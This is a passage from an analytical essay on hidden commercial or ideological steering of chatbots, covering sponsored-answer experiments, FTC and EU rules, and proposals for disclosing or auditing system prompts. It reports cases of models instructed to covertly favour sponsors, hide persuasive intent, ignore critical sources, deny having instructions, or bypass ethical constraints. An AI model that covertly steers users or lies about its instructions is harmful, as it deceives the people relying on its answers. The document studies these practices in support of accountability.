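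OpenAI says that one process writes ChatGPT's answer and another selects the advertisement. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, a news report on the test, explains that OpenAI matches advertisers' submissions with the subject of the conversation and the user's earlier interactions with advertisements. Someone who asks for recipes might see an offer for meal kits, and if several advertisers qualify, the most relevant comes first. The conversation therefore influences the advertisement, but OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence the answers. Users can avoid advertisements by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by turning them off on the Free plan and accepting fewer messages a day.

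LendEDU sold places in its ranking, while OpenAI says it sells only the space beside the answer. If that is accurate, the remaining question is whether users can tell the advertisements from the answers. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy, describes the advertisements as "barely-distinguished placements" and contrasts them with the way Google used to mark its own. The Trivago case suggests that this could matter legally, because the judges looked at size, colour and position to decide what consumers would believe. A label that users overlook might therefore not protect OpenAI, even if payment affects none of its answers.

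### Experiments with sponsored chatbots

Researchers have tested what happens when an operator tells a chatbot to favour a sponsor. Their experiments help show how easily an operator could break a promise like OpenAI's and whether anyone would notice. They are not evidence that OpenAI breaks its promise, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves.

Models often follow instructions to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. The loan assistant's rule requires a much smaller sacrifice from the user.

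*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The main estimate from the earlier paper's statistical model was 0.81, compared with the original 0.86. Both teams used GPT-4o to classify the answers, so the same classification errors could affect both results. The replication therefore also used two other models to classify them.

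The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed that users seldom notice the steering if the chatbot hides it. The researchers also tested a version that promoted the sponsored books with a "Sponsored" label and a warning. An operator can choose either version and has an obvious reason to avoid the labelled one.

A disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence if it tells people that the chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, who talked to a chatbot instructed to change their opinion on an issue and conceal that aim. One group received no disclosure, a second learned that it was talking to an AI, and a third learned of the chatbot's intent to persuade, which reduced the persuasion.

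The experiment measured opinions, not purchases, and the notice came from the survey website rather than the chatbot. The researchers also chose issues on which an earlier study had found relatively strong persuasion, so the effect may differ on other subjects. Even so, a "Sponsored" label beside an advertisement warns the user only about the advertisement, not about any slant in the answer above it.

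### European rules on paid ranking

Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited companies from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission in return for a better position. A company that fails to make these disclosures breaks the rule even if it never called its results unbiased. Under American law, by contrast, the FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead.

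The rule probably covers some chatbot answers. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. A related provision, on explaining how a service ranks products from different sellers, refers to searches by keyword, phrase "or other input", which seems broad enough to include a typed question. If the loan assistant listed three lenders and Lender A had paid to come first, it would be hard to argue that the list was not a ranking.

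The directive less clearly covers a recommendation of a single product in the middle of a paragraph. The operator could argue that a conversation is not a set of search results. A regulator could reply that naming one lender out of twenty gives it the greatest possible prominence. If payment does not affect ChatGPT's answers, the directive requires OpenAI only to identify the advertisements clearly.

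Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A company could meet that requirement without its chatbot mentioning that a lender had paid to be recommended.

### What would test OpenAI's promise

Outsiders could start by asking ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company begins to advertise. They would record how often it recommends that company, A, and a similar company, C, that doesn't advertise. The estimated effect of advertising is

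D = (A<sub>after</sub> − A<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>)

Suppose ChatGPT recommends a meal-kit company in 20% of answers before the company advertises and 27% afterwards, while its rival rises from 20% to 24%. The estimated effect of advertising is 7 − 4 = 3 percentage points. Subtracting the rival's rise removes changes that affect both companies, such as a new model that recommends meal kits more often. Detecting an effect this small would require thousands of answers, and a test of one advertiser could easily mislead, so the researchers should combine results from many advertisers.

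They would also have to begin before they knew which companies would advertise. They could ask about several hundred companies every week and wait for some of them to start advertising. A company's first advertisement would give only an approximate date for its contract, which it may have signed weeks earlier.

A more serious problem is that companies often advertise when they launch a product. A launch also brings reviews and news coverage, which may lead ChatGPT to recommend the company more often. The rival would have no such coverage, so the rise would wrongly appear in D as an effect of advertising.

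Comparing accounts at the same moment avoids this. Researchers could ask the same questions on Free accounts with advertisements turned on and on Free accounts with them turned off, and news would affect both groups equally. Comparing Free accounts with Plus accounts would be less reliable, because different plans may use different models. But if an advertiser's influence reached every account, for example through training, the two groups of Free accounts would not differ. Only the comparison over time could detect that influence, so researchers would need both tests.

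If either test found a consistent advantage for advertisers, a regulator could ask OpenAI for records like those in the LendEDU and Trivago cases. The advertising contracts would show what each company had bought, and messages from sales staff would show whether anyone had offered more than a labelled space. Logs of the text sent to the model could show whether it received the names of advertisers before it wrote its answer. The regulator should also ask which measurements OpenAI uses to choose between versions of a model. If advertising revenue is one of them, advertising could influence the answers even if no contract or prompt mentions it.

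## The US proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception

The FTC could act against LendEDU because the site had called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". Many AI companies advertise in vaguer terms, and on 1 July 2026 the agency proposed holding them to a similar standard. It published the proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the Federal Register on 7 July. Under the proposal, a company that secretly steers an AI system away from what its users want may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices.

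The FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had approved the draft 2–0 and would accept comments until 31 July. It received more than 300, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. By early December 2026, the agency did not appear to have finalised the statement or used it in a case.

Even a final policy statement would not bind companies by itself. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the FTC would need a formal rulemaking to create new obligations, and that judges would interpret Section 5 for themselves. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021.

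### From slogans to a promise

The FTC begins its argument by quoting advertising slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.

Users then rely on this promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC claims over 90% of users don't check AI answers further, citing a Forbes column based on research by Anthropic. Sayyed describes the figure as a share of occasions rather than users. He accepts that it may establish reliance, but replies that it doesn't show what people expect about a model's training.

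If a company designs its model to pursue some other aim without disclosing it, users get something different from what the company promised. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". According to Spencer Fane, the FTC treats such conduct the same whether the company's motive is profit, public pressure, employees' politics or compliance with state law.

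Ordinary errors fall outside the theory. The FTC accepts that a system usually pursues several aims and that users often expect this. In footnotes, it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect. It also concedes that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

A company could avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, according to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

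The most doubtful part of the argument is its treatment of slogans as promises. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, the agency needs outside evidence of how consumers understand an implied advertising claim if its meaning isn't evident on the advertisement's face. Sayyed considers much of the quoted language puffery, and notes that the FTC offers no survey or other test of what people took it to mean. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market research group, adds that the companies openly warn about mistakes. OpenAI, for example, states that "[a]ccuracy will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek give similar warnings.

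These warnings about how often a system fails don't really answer the FTC's complaint, which is about what the system is designed to do. A borrower who reads that the loan assistant "may not always be accurate" learns nothing about Lender A. The missing survey is harder to excuse, because the FTC could show people the advertisements and ask what they think the product is for.

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full". It argued that consumers who see a model advertised as useful and reliable would not expect it to favour liberal positions. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue. But Leah Siskind, a senior fellow there,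 told CyberScoop that the FTC was stretching Section 5 "well beyond its traditional role".

### A sponsor, a district and a deposit

The line about Lender A already breaks an express promise if the operator advertises the loan assistant as "unbiased". The proposal would matter if the operator advertised only "Find your next loan with AI". The line would still steer borrowers toward an aim they hadn't asked for and wouldn't expect, so it fits the FTC's theory well, even though most of the agency's examples concern ideology. The operator could comply by stating beside each recommendation that the assistant favors Lender A when offers are close.

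It is unclear whether this operator promised anything. The FTC found an implied promise in the marketing of companies that develop models, so a small operator with one bland slogan could say it never made one. Arnold & Porter still expects the theory to reach companies that build on somebody else's model, even if they can't control many of its features.

An instruction meant to reduce discrimination is a harder case. Suppose a lender uses an AI tool to estimate how likely applicants are to default. Without telling the lender, the tool's maker has added the line "Do not rate applicants from Eastside as riskier than others", because most people in that district belong to one ethnic group. The FTC's remarks about "equity" suggest it would see this as hidden steering at the expense of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with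 Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the assumption that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

Either side could be right about the Eastside line, depending on the data. Suppose the lender's records show a default rate of 20% in Eastside and 12% elsewhere. If the Eastside figure is wrong, perhaps because a clerk logged disputed bills as defaults, and the true rate is also 12%, the instruction removes an error of eight percentage points. If the true rate is 20%, the instruction introduces an error of the same size.

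The FTC offers no way to tell these situations apart. It also does not say what the lender expects, since a lender wants good predictions but must obey anti-discrimination laws. CyberScoop reports that two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler, asked the agency how companies could keep preventing discrimination and stereotyping under the final policy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

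The maker would have a good defence if it told the lender about the Eastside line. Many companies would prefer to give a general notice that their outputs comply with anti-discrimination law, but Arnold & Porter says it isn't clear whether that would be enough.

The third instruction is "Do not give legal advice". Suppose a tenant asks a letting agency's chatbot whether the landlord can keep a deposit. If the bot says it can't advise on the law and suggests a tenants' organisation, the tenant can see the refusal and look elsewhere, so the hidden instruction hardly misleads anyone. But if the bot describes the agency's complaints form and omits the legal right to challenge the deduction, the tenant may think the form is the only option. WhatsApp's instruction about "the ONLY correct answer" carried the same risk.

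The FTC gives no direct answer for either reply. Its exemptions don't seem to apply, because a discussion of deposits is not a cybersecurity risk and probably isn't speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. The agency would have to base its argument on what users expect.

Sayyed objects that the exemptions have no basis in deception law. An undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's request just as an undisclosed preference for equity does, so either both need disclosure or neither does, unless evidence shows that users expect one and not the other. He recommends that the FTC clarify that refusals are lawful when they are consistent with a company's disclosed policies. That would protect the bot that openly declines to advise but leave the more misleading reply open to challenge.

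### Colorado's law and the executive order

The FTC wrote the statement because Executive Order 14365, which Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed it to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order allowed 90 days, and the FTC took about 200. An earlier order had barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

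The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act. The original version imposed broad duties on companies to avoid a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, even if unintended. xAI challenged it in court on 9 April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and on 27 April a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. In May, Colorado replaced it with rules on disclosure and consumers' rights in automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

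The FTC believes that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". A developer could still be liable if its customers use a product in a discriminatory way, and might quietly distort accurate outputs to protect itself. If it kept advertising the product as accurate, it would deceive users.

Federal law can preempt, or override, a state law even if Congress didn't expressly provide for it, when nobody can obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The FTC reasons that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5 and is preempted to the extent of the conflict.

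The FTC has not identified anything in Colorado's law that requires deception. A company could adjust its outputs for Colorado and tell users that it had done so, and the FTC accepts such disclosure as a cure. Sayyed makes this argument, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. ICLE contrasts these laws with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), a Supreme Court case in which the two did conflict, because state law required makers of generic drugs to change their warning labels and federal rules prevented them from doing so on their own.

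Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might respond that Colorado's law could obstruct Section 5 by pressing developers to change outputs in ways they can't easily disclose in full. Sayyed answers that a burden of disclosure isn't enough to override a state law. ICLE also doubts the FTC's main precedent, a case about the Natural Gas Act, because Congress had regulated that field so completely that it left the states no room. By contrast, states have long enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside the FTC Act.

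Some of these critics do not oppose the agency's goal. ICLE favours a single national framework for AI, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees that some state laws raise free-speech problems. Sayyed and ICLE would both accept the narrower statement that obeying state law is no defence for a company that deceives its customers. This statement is much easier to defend, and it would still cover the Eastside line if the tool's maker had added the line to comply with Colorado's law and then advertised the tool's predictions as the most accurate available.

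### Who decides what is accurate

Many commenters fear that the FTC would have to decide which answers are true. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against the agency "acting as the Federal Truth Commission". Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that no unaltered model exists against which the FTC could measure a distortion. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise says the agency misunderstands how companies build AI systems. *A view from DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether an accurate model should reflect its training data, skewed or not, or the world.

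This objection is strong when the alleged steering happened during training. Training produces all of a model's behaviour, so there is no earlier, neutral version to compare it with. Sayyed adds that requests for marriage advice or for a judgement on a contested historical question have many defensible answers.

The objection is weaker when somebody has found a written instruction. The same product without that instruction can then serve as the reference model, so nobody has to decide which answers are true. Sayyed would limit the FTC to matters it can verify this way, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to.

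Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources, which xAI confirmed, would easily meet that standard. The FTC cites a Grok slogan as evidence of what AI companies promise but, according to CyberScoop, doesn't mention Musk's interventions in Grok's answers. The agency mentions Anthropic, which has clashed with the Trump administration, in more than half a dozen footnotes, many of which present the company as an example of ideological bias.

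Critics have reason to worry when the FTC overlooks the best-documented case and concentrates on a company at odds with the government. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) accuses the FTC of aligning itself with a political agenda. The Cato Institute notes in its public comment that the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of stories might deceive users. Commenters across the political spectrum pointed out that a later administration could use the same power against different views.

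The FTC could reply that it only compares what a company promised with what the company did, as in any advertising case. That reply works for a specific promise such as "unaffected by payment". The vaguer the promise, the more the agency has to set the standard itself. It would have to decide what the best answer to a question about immigration is, for example, to enforce a promise of "best possible output" there.

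Companies would also argue that the First Amendment protects how they shape their models' answers. ICLE compares developers to editors, because they choose the training material and set policies for the output. It relies partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social networks' choices about what to include in their main feeds as protected expression. It also cites a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York rejected a claim that the Chinese search engine Baidu had unlawfully censored pro-democracy material. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, argues that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. Sayyed notes that the Supreme Court has not decided the question for AI.

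Even if ICLE is right that a company may be free to build a hidden political slant into its chatbot, that wouldn't necessarily allow the company to advertise the chatbot as neutral. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is pursuing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and ICLE itself supports careful cases of that kind. The Baidu case concerned a state law on access to public services, not a false advertisement, so it also helps companies less than it appears to.

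Free speech protections also limit what the FTC can make a company disclose. The government can require purely factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising, but it can't make a company adopt the government's opinion of the company. Sayyed therefore thinks the FTC could require a plain description of a system's aims, but not an admission that the company puts "ideology" before its users. A notice about Lender A is clearly factual.

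### Evidence of hidden steering

The FTC offers little evidence that any company has done what the proposal describes. Sayyed traces the proposal's central factual claim to a single Fox News story from April 2026 about an Anthropic employee's remarks. According to the headline, the employee "suggested" that overcorrection by AI could address historical injustices. Even if the story is fair, a suggestion isn't evidence that Claude distorts facts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is an ordinary case about an exaggerated capability.

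Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned ordinary claims about what a product could do. DoNotPay claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, Evolv Technologies that its scanners could detect weapons, and Air AI that its conversational software worked well for customer service. To challenge such claims, the agency has to show what the product can do, or that the company had no good evidence for its claim. It doesn't need to prove that there was a hidden prompt, and none of these cases depended on one.

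They still offer a shortcut, because an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim, a requirement known as substantiation. The facial-recognition company IntelliVision advertised its software as free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence to support this. The agency could ask the loan assistant's operator what testing supports the word "unbiased". An operator that had never tested its product would have trouble defending the claim even if nobody found the line about Lender A. This works only for claims definite enough to test, so it would do little against "Meet your thinking partner".

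A year before the FTC, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried a much like theory. On 9 July 2025 he sent formal demands for information to four large technology companies, according to *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025). He asked whether they had trained their chatbots "to distort historical facts and produce biased results" while advertising them as neutral. His office said the chatbots had given "deeply misleading" answers when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism.

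Those answers are poor evidence of a hidden rule. The question is a matter of opinion, and the ranking could have come from the training data. A paired test would not help much, because the presidents have different records, so changing the name may also change the most reasonable answer. The answers might justify a request for documents, like the one Bailey sent, but they are far from proof that a company rigged its product.

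The FTC has a similar power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to file reports without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven chatbot companies about child safety. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out what AI companies promise, what users expect and whether hidden steering occurs.

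## Proposals to disclose operator instructions

The FTC can order a company to hand over its system prompts, but someone at the agency must first suspect that they are worth reading. Under other arrangements, some in use and some only proposed, operators disclose their instructions even when no one suspects a problem. Depending on the arrangement, they disclose them to the public, to customers, or to an auditor who keeps them secret.

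| Design | Who sees the instructions | When | If they are false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone | When the company chooses to publish | No special penalty, though consumer law may apply |
| Disclosure to a buyer | The customer's purchasing staff | Before the contract, or on request during it | Withheld payment or termination |
| Confidential review | Independent auditors; the public sees only a certificate | Before launch | Presumably loss of the certificate |
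| Compelled disclosure | A regulator or court | Usually after a complaint | Fines, and sometimes prosecution |

### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first release covered three models and that Anthropic promised to post later changes. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's Hidden System Prompts Offer a Peek Into How Chatbots Work* includes a version in which Anthropic told Claude not to explain its refusals, because an explanation "comes across as preachy and annoying". A user who gets an unexplained refusal can read the prompt and learn that Anthropic asked for it.

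According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. That version applies only to certain chats in which Claude can't search the web. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats, including all chats with search.

This gap matters for a claim of neutrality because an instruction about searching can determine which sources a user hears about. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was in the part of the prompt that returned search results. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has a similar rule, but a prompt for chats without search would be of little help in checking.

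Anthropic's page also leaves out the prompts of other companies that build on Claude. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that when Anthropic first published its own prompts, its head of developer relations, Alex Albert, confirmed that the updates would not apply to the API that other companies use. If the loan assistant ran on Claude, its operator would write the prompt, and the line about Lender A would not appear on Anthropic's site. Anthropic could hardly publish a customer's text without permission, but a model developer could make some disclosure a condition of using its API.

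A company faces no specific penalty for publishing an incomplete prompt, but it may deceive people if it describes the text as complete, so the wording of its promise is important. xAI promised to show every change to Grok's prompts and broke that promise within two months. Anthropic promises less and tells readers that other versions exist.

### What operators may keep confidential

OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators keep their prompts secret, but they differ on how far a model may go to protect them. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allowed a model to lie as a last resort to protect confidential text, for example by denying that it had instructions.

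Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline to reveal a system prompt or say which company's model a product uses. Claude may also take on another name and personality. But it should not deny being Claude, and Anthropic asks it to avoid even white lies, so denying that it has any instructions would break the rules. Regardless of what the operator wants, Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

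If a borrower asks the loan assistant whether it has instructions about particular lenders, the least helpful reply Anthropic's rules allow is something like "I can't discuss my instructions". This is better than a denial because it doesn't give the borrower a false belief. But it reveals very little, since nearly every commercial product has a prompt and many operators keep theirs private for ordinary reasons. Both companies' documents also describe how a model should behave, and models don't always comply.

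### Disclosure to a government buyer

Large customers can ask vendors for more than the public gets because they can refuse to buy. On 23 July 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Trump also directed the government's budget office to let vendors show this openness by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt. A slanted prompt may therefore be more acceptable if users can easily read it.

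The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how to apply the order in a memorandum known as M-26-04. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least the following for every language model they buy:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test results
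- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

System prompts are not on this list but appear at an optional level, for agencies that want more assurance about a particular use. At that level, agencies may ask about "[s]ystem-level prompts that provide natural language instructions to the model", especially instructions for handling incomplete, contradictory or disputed information. They may also ask what the vendor's filters block and how the vendor tested for bias. If the vendor didn't develop the model, they may ask what the vendor added, for example "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters".

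This last request, for the vendor's own additions, would be the most useful one for the loan assistant. Suppose a federal housing agency bought the assistant for its website. The agency would learn nothing about Lender A from a use policy, a model card, a user guide and an email address for complaints. If it also asked about the vendor's own additions, the operator would have to disclose the line about Lender A or give an incomplete answer.

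An operator still couldn't disclose what it doesn't know. Vought acknowledges that a reseller depends on the model developer's willingness to share information. OpenAI's hidden instructions for GPT-5 show that an operator may not see everything the model receives.

M-26-04 is in force until 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, and it doesn't bind agencies when they buy national security systems. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This wording could also help the government recover triple damages under the False Claims Act from a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment.

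Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate their own performance and gives existing contracts "a free pass". The first objection is fair at the basic level, where almost everything comes from the vendor. But "a free pass" is a slight overstatement, because Vought asked agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest by the time they extend them.

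### The contract clauses that followed

The Department of Energy has gone further than the OMB minimum. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), took effect on 8 May and remains in force until the department replaces or cancels it. The attached clause requires a contractor, when the government asks, to provide "information sufficient to describe" any "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". If the contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, stop using part of the product, record the failure in the contractor's performance review or terminate the contract.

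An operator can more easily be vague when describing its instructions than when disclosing their exact text. The loan assistant's operator might write that the product "takes lender relationships into account when offers are comparable". This is true, but a busy official might not realise from it that the assistant recommends a more expensive loan. The department could avoid this by asking for the exact wording of any instruction that names a company, person or source.

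The clause also requires contractors to give advance notice of important changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation, but the list omits system prompts. An operator could argue that a new line about Lender A isn't covered and not disclose it until the department next asks.

The department defines neutrality as not favouring any "political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A preference for Lender A is hard to fit into that definition, and the assistant could recommend Lender A while quoting every rate correctly. So the department might learn of the preference through the request for prompts and still have no clear breach of neutrality to punish. American purchasing rules grew out of a dispute about politics and deal poorly with commercial favouritism.

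The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that other agencies use, instead proposed in its June 2026 draft to bar contractors from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogma". The draft listed ways they might do so, including through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and system prompts. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, thought that listing so many methods made the ban harder to evade.

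The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it removes the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must still provide documentation and testing methods on request (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

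The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own regulations before completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A vendor therefore can't avoid the clause by using a standard contract that keeps everything confidential.

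GSA also reserves the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. In the June draft, it could run these tests unannounced and without disclosing its benchmarks beforehand. Such testing means a buyer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's description of the product. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, which may be too slow, since the old instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts were live for only 16 hours.

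The Pentagon followed on 20 October with templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the requirements into contracts. Harper reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory but that military departments can adapt the language to the risks of each purchase.

A powerful buyer may use disclosure to impose its own slant. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and feared it could be code for content the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left officials less room to pressure vendors than earlier drafts had, but still left some. Publishing the prompts would reduce this risk because outsiders could see what an agency had asked a vendor to change. Under the purchasing rules,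 vendors give the information to the agency, and the people who later use its chatbot may never see it.

### Confidential review and a certificate

Lin and colleagues propose that operators submit their prompts to independent auditors before launch, so that the prompts could be checked without being made public. The auditors would look for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that met the standard would receive a public certificate. If a prompt failed, its operator would get a detailed report and advice on fixing it.

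A certificate is much easier for a borrower to use than a prompt. It also addresses the operator's concern about rivals and attackers, as long as the auditors keep the prompt secure. But Lin and colleagues do not specify the practical arrangements.

If operators choose and pay their auditors, an auditor known for strictness may lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many of the top-rated ones failed. A regulator could instead charge every operator a fee and assign the auditors itself. That would remove the incentive to please the client, but it would require a law, and small operators would object to the cost.

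A certificate also covers only the version of the prompt that auditors reviewed. If an operator edits its prompt twice a week, reviewing every version in full would mean about 100 reviews a year. Auditors could instead review only the changed lines and give priority to any that mention a company, a person or a source. For example, they would look closely at a changed line about Lender A but quickly pass a correction to the formatting rules.

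Someone still has to make sure that the repeat checks happen. The FTC accused TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping promised annual rechecks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 while the sites kept displaying the seals. An outdated seal can do harm because people who trust it stop checking for themselves.

The hardest part is deciding what standard to use. Lin and colleagues tie their eight audit dimensions to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which leaves many commercial questions unsettled. They list conflicts of interest as a subject for confidential review, but none of the eight dimensions is specifically about such conflicts.

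To check a claim of neutrality, the auditor would have to read the assistant's advertising as well as its prompt. The prompt's line about Lender A might be acceptable in an assistant that carries Lender A's name, but an assistant advertised as "unbiased" should lose its certificate over it. The certificate should state the claim the auditor checked, such as "no lender pays to affect recommendations", because borrowers will probably read a general seal as approval of everything.

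An operator could also submit a clean prompt and run a different one. Inspecting the submitted text can't reveal this, so the scheme would need attestation, a signed proof of which text the service used.

### What authorities can demand

EU authorities can already obtain a system prompt in many cases. Under a 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, every member state must have an authority that can demand any document or data relevant to a suspected infringement, in any format. The authority must also be able to inspect a company's premises and make test purchases under a false identity. These powers cover infringements of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which would apply to the loan assistant's advertising.

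The directive also lets courts and authorities require a company to supply evidence for its factual claims, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. An authority could therefore ask the operator to justify the claim "unbiased" before seeing the prompt.

Other European laws cover particular companies or problems. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from them and fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns the developer's duties under the Act, so it is of little use against a small company that writes a misleading prompt for somebody else's model. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission order the largest online platforms to give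 access to their algorithms and explain them. Data-protection authorities can demand information from any company that processes personal data, so the Irish regulator could ask WhatsApp for its support assistant's current instructions.

Individuals have a narrower right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company that ran the check considered part of the explanation a trade secret, it had to show that part to the authority or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. The judgment concerns automated decisions with serious effects on a person,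 such as refusing a loan, and probably wouldn't cover a recommendation to apply to Lender A.

Outside the EU, the FTC and American state attorneys general can also demand documents, as can the ACCC, which used a compulsory request against Trivago. These authorities can ask for everything, including filters, training records, contracts and emails. But by the time somebody complains, the operator may have replaced the prompt several times, and it may not have saved the old versions.

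Requiring operators to keep their instructions would cost them very little. A prompt of 30,000 characters takes up about 30 kilobytes, so a new version every day for a year would take up about 11 megabytes, as much as a few photographs. Each version would need a date and the name of whoever approved it. With such a record, xAI could have shown who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025, at least to an authority entitled to ask.

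The Shanghai case shows how useful a system prompt can be as evidence once a court has it. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that the two developers had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" of their companion app. A chatbot's obscene reply could be accidental or provoked by a user, so written instructions that call for such replies are much better evidence that the developers wanted them.

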